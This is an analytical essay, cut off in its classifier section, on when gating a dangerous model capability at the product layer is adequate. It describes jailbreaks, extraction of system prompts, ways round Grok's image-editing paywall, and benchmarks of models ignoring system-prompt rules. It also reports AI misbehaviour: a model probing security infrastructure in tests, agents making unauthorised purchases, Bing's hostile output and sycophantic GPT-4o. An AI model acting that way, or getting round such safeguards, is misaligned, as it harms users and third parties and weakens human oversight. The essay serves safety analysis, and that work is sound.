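# When is gating a capability at the product layer an adequate mitigation?

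## Capabilities found after launch and the places a limit can be put

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or actions in response to what a user sends it. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Because engineers don't write in each ability individually, a developer learns what a new model can do mostly by testing it, and some abilities are discovered only after the public has the model. A few of these abilities are dangerous, such as helping a user develop a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network.

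The developer can then change the model, by training it further or by building the next one from different data. Or it can leave the model unchanged and limit the ability's use at the product layer, which is everything a service operator controls outside the weights: the app, the account rules, the standing instructions that precede each user's message, and the filters that screen requests and answers. Such a limit is called a gate. The ability is still in the model, and the gate determines who can use it and for what. Gates are quick to put up and easy to adjust, but they give no protection once someone gets around them.

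### Why abilities surface late

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling incidents with models already on the market, gives two reasons a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. Either the tests missed it, or the model became more capable later, when people found better ways of using it.

More diligent testing would catch only some of the problems that tests miss. A general-purpose model has more uses than any team can try. Some harms arise only outside the laboratory, for example when the model interacts with another program or a criminal has an idea that no tester had. O'Brien and colleagues also feared that a deceptive model might behave well whenever it inferred that someone was watching. In 2023 that was mostly conjecture, but one precondition for it has since been observed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,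 models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could overlook dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is a mild example. Within about a week, TechSpot reported, users were giving it selfies and photos of restaurant menus and asking where they were taken. In a small trial in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), ChatGPT correctly located five of eight photographs. The worry was that a stalker could trace a person from a picture on social media. OpenAI's staff may well have known that the model could do this. But OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (the safety document that accompanies the models) shows that the severe risks the company tracked at launch were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, none of which covers locating a stranger from a photo.

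A released model can become more capable without another expensive round of training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed additions that can achieve this, such as web browsing and other tools, prompting methods, and scaffolds, which are programs that break a task into steps and call the model repeatedly. They measured each gain by the extra training compute needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the additions were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

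The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides similar evidence. On SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, the institute compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the best agent built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since narrowed, and the institute finds it hard to tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has too few difficult problems left to show a difference.

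In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with access, ran other frontier models through the same agent software and saw them find a fair number of the same bugs, but they fell short at chaining the bugs into a working attack. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) describes a similar trial with two publicly available models and concludes that the main building blocks were available to anyone, though reliable use of them was not. Vidoc sells security services, and its trial used flaws that were already public and patched, which are easier to find than new ones. Even so, restricting the newest model does little to limit older models that already have part of its capability when run with good agent software.

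An operator's own settings can have the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises its hourly cap on prompts. The model has not been retrained, but agent programs that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and a political group soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the cap, with exemptions for customers such as emergency services.

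A company may also gate a capability that it suspects at launch but has not confirmed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user pastes in a web server's code and asks for a program that would break into it. Operators arrange their systems differently, but the request typically takes the following path.

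The request reaches the model through a surface, which may be the developer's own app, a cloud reseller, or an API, the connection other companies' programs use to send requests. At the surface, the interface layer controls what a user can send and switch on, such as web browsing, running code, long documents or fine-tuning a private copy. Two surfaces of one model may treat the same event differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an example from GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September. If a monitor pauses one of Astra's tasks as possibly unauthorised, a ChatGPT user may get the chance to review the action and continue, while over the API the task stops.

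Next, still within the interface layer, the operator's software checks the account. It looks up whether the account is banned, how many requests it has made this hour, and whether its owner has passed an identity check that allows wider access. The result can affect the answer as well as whether the user is let in. Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so the same question about the web server might get help on one account and a refusal on another.

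The software then assembles the text that the model will process. The system prompt goes at the top and contains the operator's instructions about the product, its tone and its forbidden subjects, which might include attack code. Developers train models to rank these instructions above anything the user types. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate for Astra when the company's automated attacker tried to override higher-ranking instructions, though this covers only one family of attacks. The prohibition is still text, and it works only as long as the model complies.

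An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores a request before the main model answers, to judge whether the request falls inside a forbidden area. If the score is high, the operator can block the request, end the session or pass the case to a human reviewer. The operator can also use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with many biology questions to Claude Fable 5.

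If the web-server request gets through, it reaches the model, where two layers that the developer prepared long before take effect. The first is the training data. A developer can filter out selected material before training so that the ability never forms, or forms only weakly. The second is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Developers use it mainly to teach refusals, and sometimes to attempt unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge the model has already acquired. A model with good refusal training would refuse this request even if every earlier check had failed.

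If the model complies, an output classifier scores the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway. Whatever the classifier lets through goes to the user. The operator may also keep logs, search them later for patterns that aren't visible in any single message, and suspend the accounts responsible.

Testing one of these parts gives little information about the others. OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests in its system card (a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards) with the production classifiers off, so an attack that succeeds in those tests might fail against the product. A product can also withstand attacks because its classifiers are good, even if the model behind them would answer almost anything.

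### Ability, tendency and access

A mitigation can reduce what a model is able to do, reduce its tendency to do it, or restrict who can get it to do it. Public argument about safeguards often conflates the three. Astra is a single product in which they are distinct.

OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework, meaning that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is less prone to misuse that ability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. In a separate test with decoy targets, Sol tried to get into surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted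 access by opening advanced security work first to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. Neither the refusals nor the access rules reduced what the model's weights can do.

Of the five layers, only the training data directly affects ability. Unlearning also targets ability, but its success is doubtful. Refusal training and the system prompt both affect tendency, though the system prompt is outside the weights. The interface and the classifiers control access by determining which people and requests can reach the ability and which answers are returned.

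An ordinary customer using a chat window may not be able to tell whether a model is refusing to answer or lacks the capability. O'Brien and colleagues observe that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability, but they allow that it might be classed with removal where it is effective for the people using the service. The difference matters when someone can retrain the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal training, and modest further training may restore "unlearned" knowledge.

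The Forum reports that developers rely less on limiting a model's abilities than on measures applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably. Filtering everything that could help an attacker out of the training data would also remove much of what a vaccine researcher or a network defender needs, and a model may still learn a dangerous skill by combining material that looks harmless.

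### What a developer can do once the model is out

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five classes. A developer can restrict users, by blocking particular people or serving only an approved list. It can limit frequency, by capping prompts, calls to other software, or the number of applications customers build on the model. It can restrict features, by shortening the text the model can handle at once, withdrawing customer fine-tuning, filtering outputs, or trying to train a specific capability away. It can restrict use cases, for instance by banning high-stakes applications, cutting off tools, or offering a narrower version of the model. The last class is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

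The scheme classifies restrictions by what the customer loses, so one class can include limits at different layers. Output filtering and the removal of a capability both count as feature restrictions, though the filter is a gate and the removal changes the weights. The classes also differ greatly in how much they disrupt other people. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies have built into their systems would be more disruptive, and O'Brien and colleagues expect firms to hesitate to do it, especially if competitors keep operating.

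They say the whole scheme works only while the developer controls access. They call the restrictions largely unenforceable for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A thief who copies the weights also escapes the restrictions, and a business partner that hosts its own copy must agree to apply them. The table compares the five layers against that condition.

| Layer | What the developer changes | Rough time to deploy | Does the limit survive if someone else runs the weights? |
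|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Features, permitted users, request caps | Minutes to days | No |
| System prompt | The text ahead of the user's message | Minutes to hours | No |
| Classifier | A separate model that screens requests and answers | Hours for a new threshold, weeks for a rewrite | No |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | Days to weeks, plus testing | Partly: it travels with the weights, but more training can undo it |
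| Training data | The material from which the next model learns | Months | Largely, unless the holder supplies the missing knowledge |

Two of the times are based on published sources. O'Brien and colleagues say that making a base model takes months, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions "several weeks" for rewriting one classifier's rules before retraining it. The others are order-of-magnitude estimates, and testing can lengthen any of them.

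The limits that can be imposed quickly are the ones that stop working when someone else obtains the weights. To deal with this, O'Brien and colleagues propose containment first, then remediation. If a user is designing a pathogen with the model's help, the developer immediately disables the account. If the design has already spread, the developer also restricts access to an approved list of users so that nobody repeats it. Remediation addresses the underlying problem, perhaps by removing the capability or training the model not to produce such outputs. It takes longer because the repair needs testing and may break something else. They want an extremely high bar for redeploying any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. Under this plan, most gates are temporary measures that give the developer time to make the repair. OpenAI, by contrast, knew of Astra's Critical ability before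 launch and left it in the weights. It released the model after judging that refusal training, monitoring and restricted access together made the risk low enough.

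## Limiting features and choosing users

An operator can use the interface layer to limit what a product does for everyone or to decide who can use it. Neither limit requires the system to judge whether a particular request is harmful, so both are predictable and easy to implement, but they also affect many people who were doing nothing wrong.

### What each limit can stop

Removing a feature is the bluntest option. If an app has no way to upload a photograph, no prompt can make it edit one. But people with good reasons to edit photographs lose the feature too, and the ability remains available anywhere the operator has left it on. O'Brien and colleagues list some narrower versions for AI agents, such as letting a model answer questions but not carry out tasks, or preventing it from setting new sub-goals for itself.

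An operator can keep a feature but cap how much each person uses it. Limiting prompts per hour can slow a disinformation campaign, which needs many outputs. It offers little protection when one good answer is enough, such as a workable design for a pathogen. For that case, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs. An operator can also cap the length of a conversation, so that the product discards the history and starts over after a set number of exchanges.

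To restrict particular users, a developer has to know who they are. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can identify paying customers more easily than people who reach the model through another company's application. To restrict people who use that application, the developer may need the other company to check its customers and share what it learns. Blocking an internet address is quicker, but the address identifies a connection, not the person using it.

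A paywall deters casual users and links the rest to their payment details, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to pay. An age check can keep children from viewing pornography, though it doesn't protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads. A regional block lets an operator obey one country's law without changing the product elsewhere. However, users can disguise their location, and the block has no effect on material made abroad and posted online.

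All of these limits work better when people have little interest in getting around them, as was mostly true of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot that ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4. Feedback was mostly good, but the chatbot became hostile or professed love in some long conversations. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) describes a session in which it repeatedly insulted an Associated Press reporter's looks, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Calling itself Sydney, the chatbot told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible shopping advice and then went back to declaring its love.

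Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft suspected that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it.

Both explanations fit the way the system worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model received the user's latest message along with recent conversation history, search results and standing instructions. A strange or hostile exchange therefore became part of the input for the next reply, and a long session gave such exchanges more chances to build up.

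Microsoft's remedy, announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, was a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn meant one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic, and the old conversation no longer went to the model. Microsoft said that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

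Some testers complained about losing long chats. Within days Microsoft raised the cap to six turns per session and 60 per day, and promised to raise it further as it improved the model (*The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*). By 1 June the limits had reached 30 and 300, according to *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023). Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, so by then the company must have been relying on other changes, which the cap had given it time to make, to prevent problems in long conversations.

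The cap suited the problem because it removed the condition that produced the bad behaviour, and few users had a reason to get around it, since most had come to search the web. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the disturbing cases were "literally a handful" among a million testers. A determined user could still open a new session at once, and the original daily allowance covered ten full sessions. But Microsoft could tolerate an occasional failure of the cap, since the usual result was an unpleasant message shown to the user who had sought it.

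The effect of the cap alone is hard to tell because Microsoft published figures on how long people chatted, but not on how often Bing's replies turned hostile before and after the change. The chatbot had also started declining to continue many conversations, which would have reduced bad exchanges at any length. Microsoft added the cap only after the public had found the problem. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that Microsoft had released the product irresponsibly given how many people would use it. Microsoft responded that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats.

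### Grok's image editing in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it as a separate service or on Musk's social network X, where it has its own account and replies to users in public. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users discovered that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes sexualised images that users made, without consent, from ordinary photos of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), users in some cases had Grok depict children undressed or suffering physical harm.

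Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images per hour. Vergnolle cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that there were at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Many of the images appeared on the same network where the victims had posted their photos, so a user could make and distribute an image in a single step.

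X first responded with a paywall. By Friday 9 January, Grok's account was replying to non-subscribers that only paying users could generate or edit images, with a link to subscribe. This cut off the vast majority of X users. Figueiredo (2026) noted in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* that anyone still using the feature had to supply full account and payment details. News coverage that day described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes from the account.

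But the paywall covered only one route to Grok. Gold reported for CNN, in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*, that images uploaded to X still had an "edit image" button that let any user reach Grok without paying. Someone who couldn't generate images through the account could use that button on the same website, without a jailbreak or a stolen password.

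Even a paywall on every surface would have been poorly suited to preventing this harm. Bing's hostile replies had mostly upset the user, whereas Grok's victims were other people, who were harmed whether or not the person undressing them in a photograph had a subscription. Payment details might help the police find an offender afterwards, but paying customers could still make the images.

On 14 January X said that "technological measures" would now prevent the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers (TechSpot, 2026). X kept the paywall on image generation through the account as an extra layer of protection. TechSpot also mentioned reports that the new restriction was easy to bypass. *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that by then California's attorney general had opened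 an investigation and multiple countries had blocked access to the chatbot or taken other steps against it. A national block is far cruder than X's restriction because it also removes every other use of the chatbot in that country.

Later checks found that X's measures had not solved the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters tested Grok again and found that it still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user said the subjects had not consented. Those requests stated the lack of consent openly, so disguised prompts can't explain the failure. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Some of those images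 could have been old, so the finding is better evidence of what the site was hosting than of what Grok would still make. However, Clubic adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating in public.

Grok is weaker evidence against interface limits in general than it might appear, because xAI seems to have put so little work into its safeguards. Vergnolle cites reporting on internal documents that only two or three people were responsible for preventing major harms for most of 2025, while Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year, according to an outside estimate. She argues that the company deliberately removed guardrails or chose not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A better-staffed company would probably have noticed the open button, but it would still have had to find every such route while many users were looking for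 one.

#### Where the cases stand

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open. In February Ofcom explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service. The UK's Online Safety Act broadly covers content that users share with one another or find through search, and it generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes privately for one person. The same image could therefore raise different legal questions depending on which of the company's products generated it.

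When Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October, it had narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content and had reached no provisional finding. It had also found a fault in X's age checks that, in certain circumstances, let users who had not proved their age see pornography. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

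The European Commission opened a case on 26 January, and Vergnolle still treated it as undecided on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Britain's data protection authority has been investigating X and xAI since February. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes private lawsuits by plaintiffs who say that Grok created naked images from photos of them as children. Musk's rocket company SpaceX put the legal risk from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing, according to Clubic. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December.

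### Vetted access

Most people who asked Grok to undress a stranger had no legitimate purpose. Requests about software flaws are different, because a defender and an attacker may need the same answer. Vetted access deals with this by removing some safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose the operator has checked.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the clearest example. It began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and its partners are cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. In June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $50 per million output tokens,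 but unlike Grok's subscribers, Anthropic's customers could not get the less restricted version simply by paying.

Existing users of Mythos Preview could upgrade immediately. Anthropic said it would add more partners in consultation with the US government, and planned a more systematic way for cybersecurity organisations to apply through a dedicated programme. It also planned a separate programme for a small number of researchers at life science organisations. For them, it would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so a researcher designing a gene therapy would not also get help breaking into computers.

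The checks continue after a customer is admitted. Anthropic keeps all traffic to this class of models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services, to look for new attacks and for misuse spread over many requests. It logs each time a staff member looks at the data. The announcement gives much less detail about how Anthropic verifies an applicant's identity or the purpose of their work.

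OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is open to individuals as well as organisations. When it launched in February 2026, a person could verify their identity with OpenAI, and a business could request access for a whole team. Those who qualify face fewer obstacles when they do defensive security work, and a smaller, invitation-only group can apply for more permissive models. The scheme can reach freelance researchers whom a partnership between large organisations would probably miss, but it also means OpenAI must check far more people.

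#### What defenders gain

The main argument for vetting is that the alternatives take a useful tool away from people who need it. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. Nine of the 14 protein targets in their study produced strong candidates. These are a developer's results with its own product, but they suggest what a medical researcher might lose when Fable 5 passes a biology question to the weaker model.

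Vetting also allows a company to be stricter with the public. Anthropic admitted that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. That caution is easier to defend if a security team whose harmless requests keep getting caught can get vetted access instead. Sally Vincent, a threat researcher at the security company Exabeam, said in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* (2026) that the way Anthropic had deployed the model was in some ways more interesting than the model itself. She saw the deployment as a sign of growing recognition that safety depends on access controls and governance as well as training.

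#### Who is left out, and who gets in

Critics can fairly object that someone has to choose which defenders get access. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may face the same attackers as a Glasswing partner, but with a weaker tool. The US government's role in expanding the programme also gives the United States influence over which organisations in other countries get access. Opening applications to more organisations would help, though small groups may struggle to document their work as well as large companies.

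Being chosen doesn't guarantee continued access either. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, and partners who had passed its checks lost the model at the same time as everyone else. Anthropic later restored both models. A security team that relies on a hosted model can suddenly lose it, perhaps halfway through repairing a serious flaw, whereas it could keep using software installed on its own machines during a supplier's dispute or emergency.

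Another weakness of identity checks is that they establish only who opened an account, who may not be the person using it months later. An employee can misuse valid access, or an outsider can steal it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters are failing under a wave of attacks. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but shuts everyone out because the attackers are skilled enough to break into those customers' accounts. Admitting more defenders would make vetted access fairer, but it would also give attackers more accounts to target.

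## Instructions in the system prompt

An operator can use the system prompt to forbid one kind of request without removing a whole feature. For example, an operator can add "do not identify people in photos" to stop a chatbot from naming strangers in users' pictures. Users can still upload a photo of a plant and ask what it is.

### How the instruction works

The model receives the new sentence in the same input as the user's photo and question, with markers showing who supplied each part, and generates a reply from all of it. The instruction makes the model less likely to name the person, but nothing in this process checks whether the reply complies with it. By contrast, ordinary code enforced Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations, regardless of what the model would have written.

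The markers alone don't make a model favour the operator. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that many attacks succeeded because models often gave an operator's instructions the same priority as text from users and strangers. Their remedy was to train models to follow an explicit ranking. OpenAI's current version ranks the company's own system messages first, then the product developer's instructions, then the user's requests, and last the output of tools, such as a web page the model has opened. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers. When a student begs for the solution, the model should offer a first step instead.

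*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking precisely. The model should start with all possible replies and go through the roles from highest rank to lowest, keeping only the replies that each role's instructions allow. If a role's instructions would leave no replies, the model should ignore those instructions. Under the photo rule, a request to answer in French leaves many acceptable replies, so the model should answer in French. A request for the stranger's name leaves none, so the model should ignore it.

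To teach this, Guo and colleagues trained a model on thousands of small conflicts. Each paired a simple rule, such as avoiding a certain word, with a lower-ranking message that a second model wrote to make the first break the rule. The second model could test its drafts on the model in training and revise them. A short program checked whether each reply kept the rule, and training reinforced the replies that did. Some tasks were harmless requests that only looked forbidden, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing everything. When the researchers left those tasks out, the average helpfulness score on their safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

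Training of this kind makes the model tend to obey, but developers don't present it as a guarantee. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, acknowledges that the model may not always do so.

### How often models comply

Early results were poor. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models followed a single rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When two rules conflicted, putting one in the system prompt did not reliably determine which one the model followed. *IHEval* (2025) tested adding a paragraph that told models to prioritize the system message and found no noticeable improvement.

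Newer models do better, though unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, running each conflict five times. The models kept the operator's rule in 84.6% of cases on average. Among the 12 configurations reported in detail, GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model, scored 60.4%. Results also varied by type of rule, with models averaging 93.8% on restrictions of topic or stance but only 53.2% when the system prompt banned them from using any tools.

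On a shared set of tests, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Indirect requests for the forbidden thing succeeded slightly more often than direct ones. But the difference was large for Grok 4.20, which complied with the rule on 96.3% of direct requests and 86.3% of indirect ones.

These tests used a single user message and mostly harmless rules, and the models were older than today's best. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score against OpenAI's own automated attacks suggests that the leading developers have since improved. An operator that runs an open-weight model has less reason for confidence. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts, first with the opposing rules in separate channels and then with both in the user's message. Only three models gave a rule more weight when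 it was in the system prompt, and three others, two Llama models and a Qwen model, gave it less.

OpenAI has also measured the effect of a policy it uses in its products, which instructs agents to get the user's approval before certain steps, such as making a purchase. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without the policy and 7.4% with it. For Astra, whose training had already made such mistakes less common, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy made a bigger difference for Sol, which was more prone to these mistakes, but both models still made some unauthorised transactions with it.

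### Long chats, competing instructions and persistent users

Models tend to follow a rule set at the start of a conversation less often as the conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. When the user set one rule at the start, such as writing without pronouns, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. With three rules, it fell by 38%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by no more than 12% in the simpler settings. These rules came from the user and mostly concerned style, so adherence to rules in a system prompt might decline less.

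Repeating a rule during a conversation seems to help a model follow it. In a small test in *Drift No More?* (2025), a Llama model began exceeding its word limit on the second turn and obeyed it again when a reminder restated it on the fourth. An operator can insert such reminders automatically, or cap conversation length, as Microsoft did.

Other instructions, including the operator's own, can also weaken a restriction. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave AI agents tasks they could not complete within the rules. Adding a prompt that urged persistence raised the rate of violations from 38.9% to 68.8% in a group of open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. A product team could easily add a similar line to make an agent more useful, without realising that it weakened a safety rule elsewhere in the prompt.

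A high compliance rate per request can be a poor guide to how well a rule will hold against users who keep trying. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote US workers, with qualifications from high school diplomas to doctorates, to make GPT-5-Mini break harmless test rules such as keeping a PIN secret. Those who succeeded against a particular rule and system shared a bounty, usually $510. A single attempt worked only 1.5% of the time, but the workers averaged 33 attempts per task and eventually succeeded on 36.2% of tasks. After the model received the ranking training, they succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, and on 7.1% when a second copy of the model also checked each reply.

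### Two emergencies in 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The sycophantic new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

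The edit reached users within hours, but OpenAI said only that it was meant to mitigate "much of the negative impact". The company traced the problem mainly to training, where a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. An instruction could discourage flattery in each conversation, but it did not remove the tendency from the model's weights.

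The original prompt may have made things worse. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that it included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. It also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, who said the system message at launch had unintended effects. OpenAI's fuller account, published three days later, does not mention this. Willison, a software developer, got both prompts from a well-known jailbreaker who had extracted them from ChatGPT, so an operator shouldn't count on keeping the wording of a restriction secret.

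Withdrawing the update took only a day longer than editing the prompt, because OpenAI had an earlier, better-behaved model ready to restore. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in every recent version of its model can't do that, and may have to rely on an instruction for much longer.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's account on X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then made claims about violence against white people in South Africa. Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI reversed its prompt changes after the racist responses. Grok also questioned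 the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, but xAI did not say whether the same edit caused this.

A few months earlier, in February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit after Grok briefly censored some sources. This time the company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a harmful edit, though perhaps only after it has taken effect.

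The person who edited Grok's prompt added an instruction, but could have deleted a safety rule just as easily. Retraining a model takes more time and usually more people, so colleagues have more chances to object. Rules can also disappear in routine, authorised rewrites. Willison noticed that Anthropic's app prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed the model to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, and that the prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer encouraged this. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but an operator that depends on a particular sentence has to check that it is still in the prompt after each revision.

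### Developers who write their own prompt

Even a carefully guarded system prompt applies only in the products where the operator uses it. Developers who reach a model through an API normally write their own. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that updates to the prompt in its apps "do not apply to the Claude API". Outsiders also can't easily check what prompt the apps use, because for current models the page publishes only one version of the core prompt, from some chats with web search turned off.

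If an operator puts the photo rule only in its own app, another company can connect the same model to a photo service through the API and leave the rule out of its prompt, without needing a jailbreak. Whether the model names strangers there will depend on its refusal training and on any other checks the operator applies to API traffic. OpenAI's ranking has a level above the developer's, so the operator of such a system could in principle send the rule with every request, but it would have to decide to do so.

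OpenAI includes a standard prompt in all its own products, partly to prevent the model from misleading users, but it ran Astra's deception tests without that prompt. The results are therefore more useful to an API developer than tests of the finished app would be.

### Where an instruction is enough

A system-prompt restriction works well when most users have no reason to get around it and an occasional failure does little damage. A few students will get the answer out of the maths tutor, for example, but it will still be useful to the rest. An instruction can also improve safety for ordinary users on more serious subjects, if the developer has trained the model to follow it. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini a written safety policy in its system prompt and tested it on difficult conversations about disallowed content. It still behaved unsafely 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the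 version with the ranking training.

The rule against identifying people in photos is a harder case. It would probably stop most people who were idly curious about a stranger. But a stalker needs only one correct name and can ask thirty times, or find an app without the rule, and the person in the photograph is the one harmed. The operator should add the instruction right away as a stopgap while it builds a limit that doesn't depend on the model's compliance. The same is true of help with weapons or break-ins, where even one failure in ten thousand attempts may be too many if an attacker can automate them.

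## Classifiers that block requests or send them to a weaker model

Unlike an instruction in the system prompt, a classifier can stop an answer that the main model would otherwise give. But it also lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones, and an operator who adjusts it to reduce one kind of mistake usually increases the other. This trade-off is less severe when a program can easily recognise the forbidden content.

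### An easy case: GPT-4o's voice

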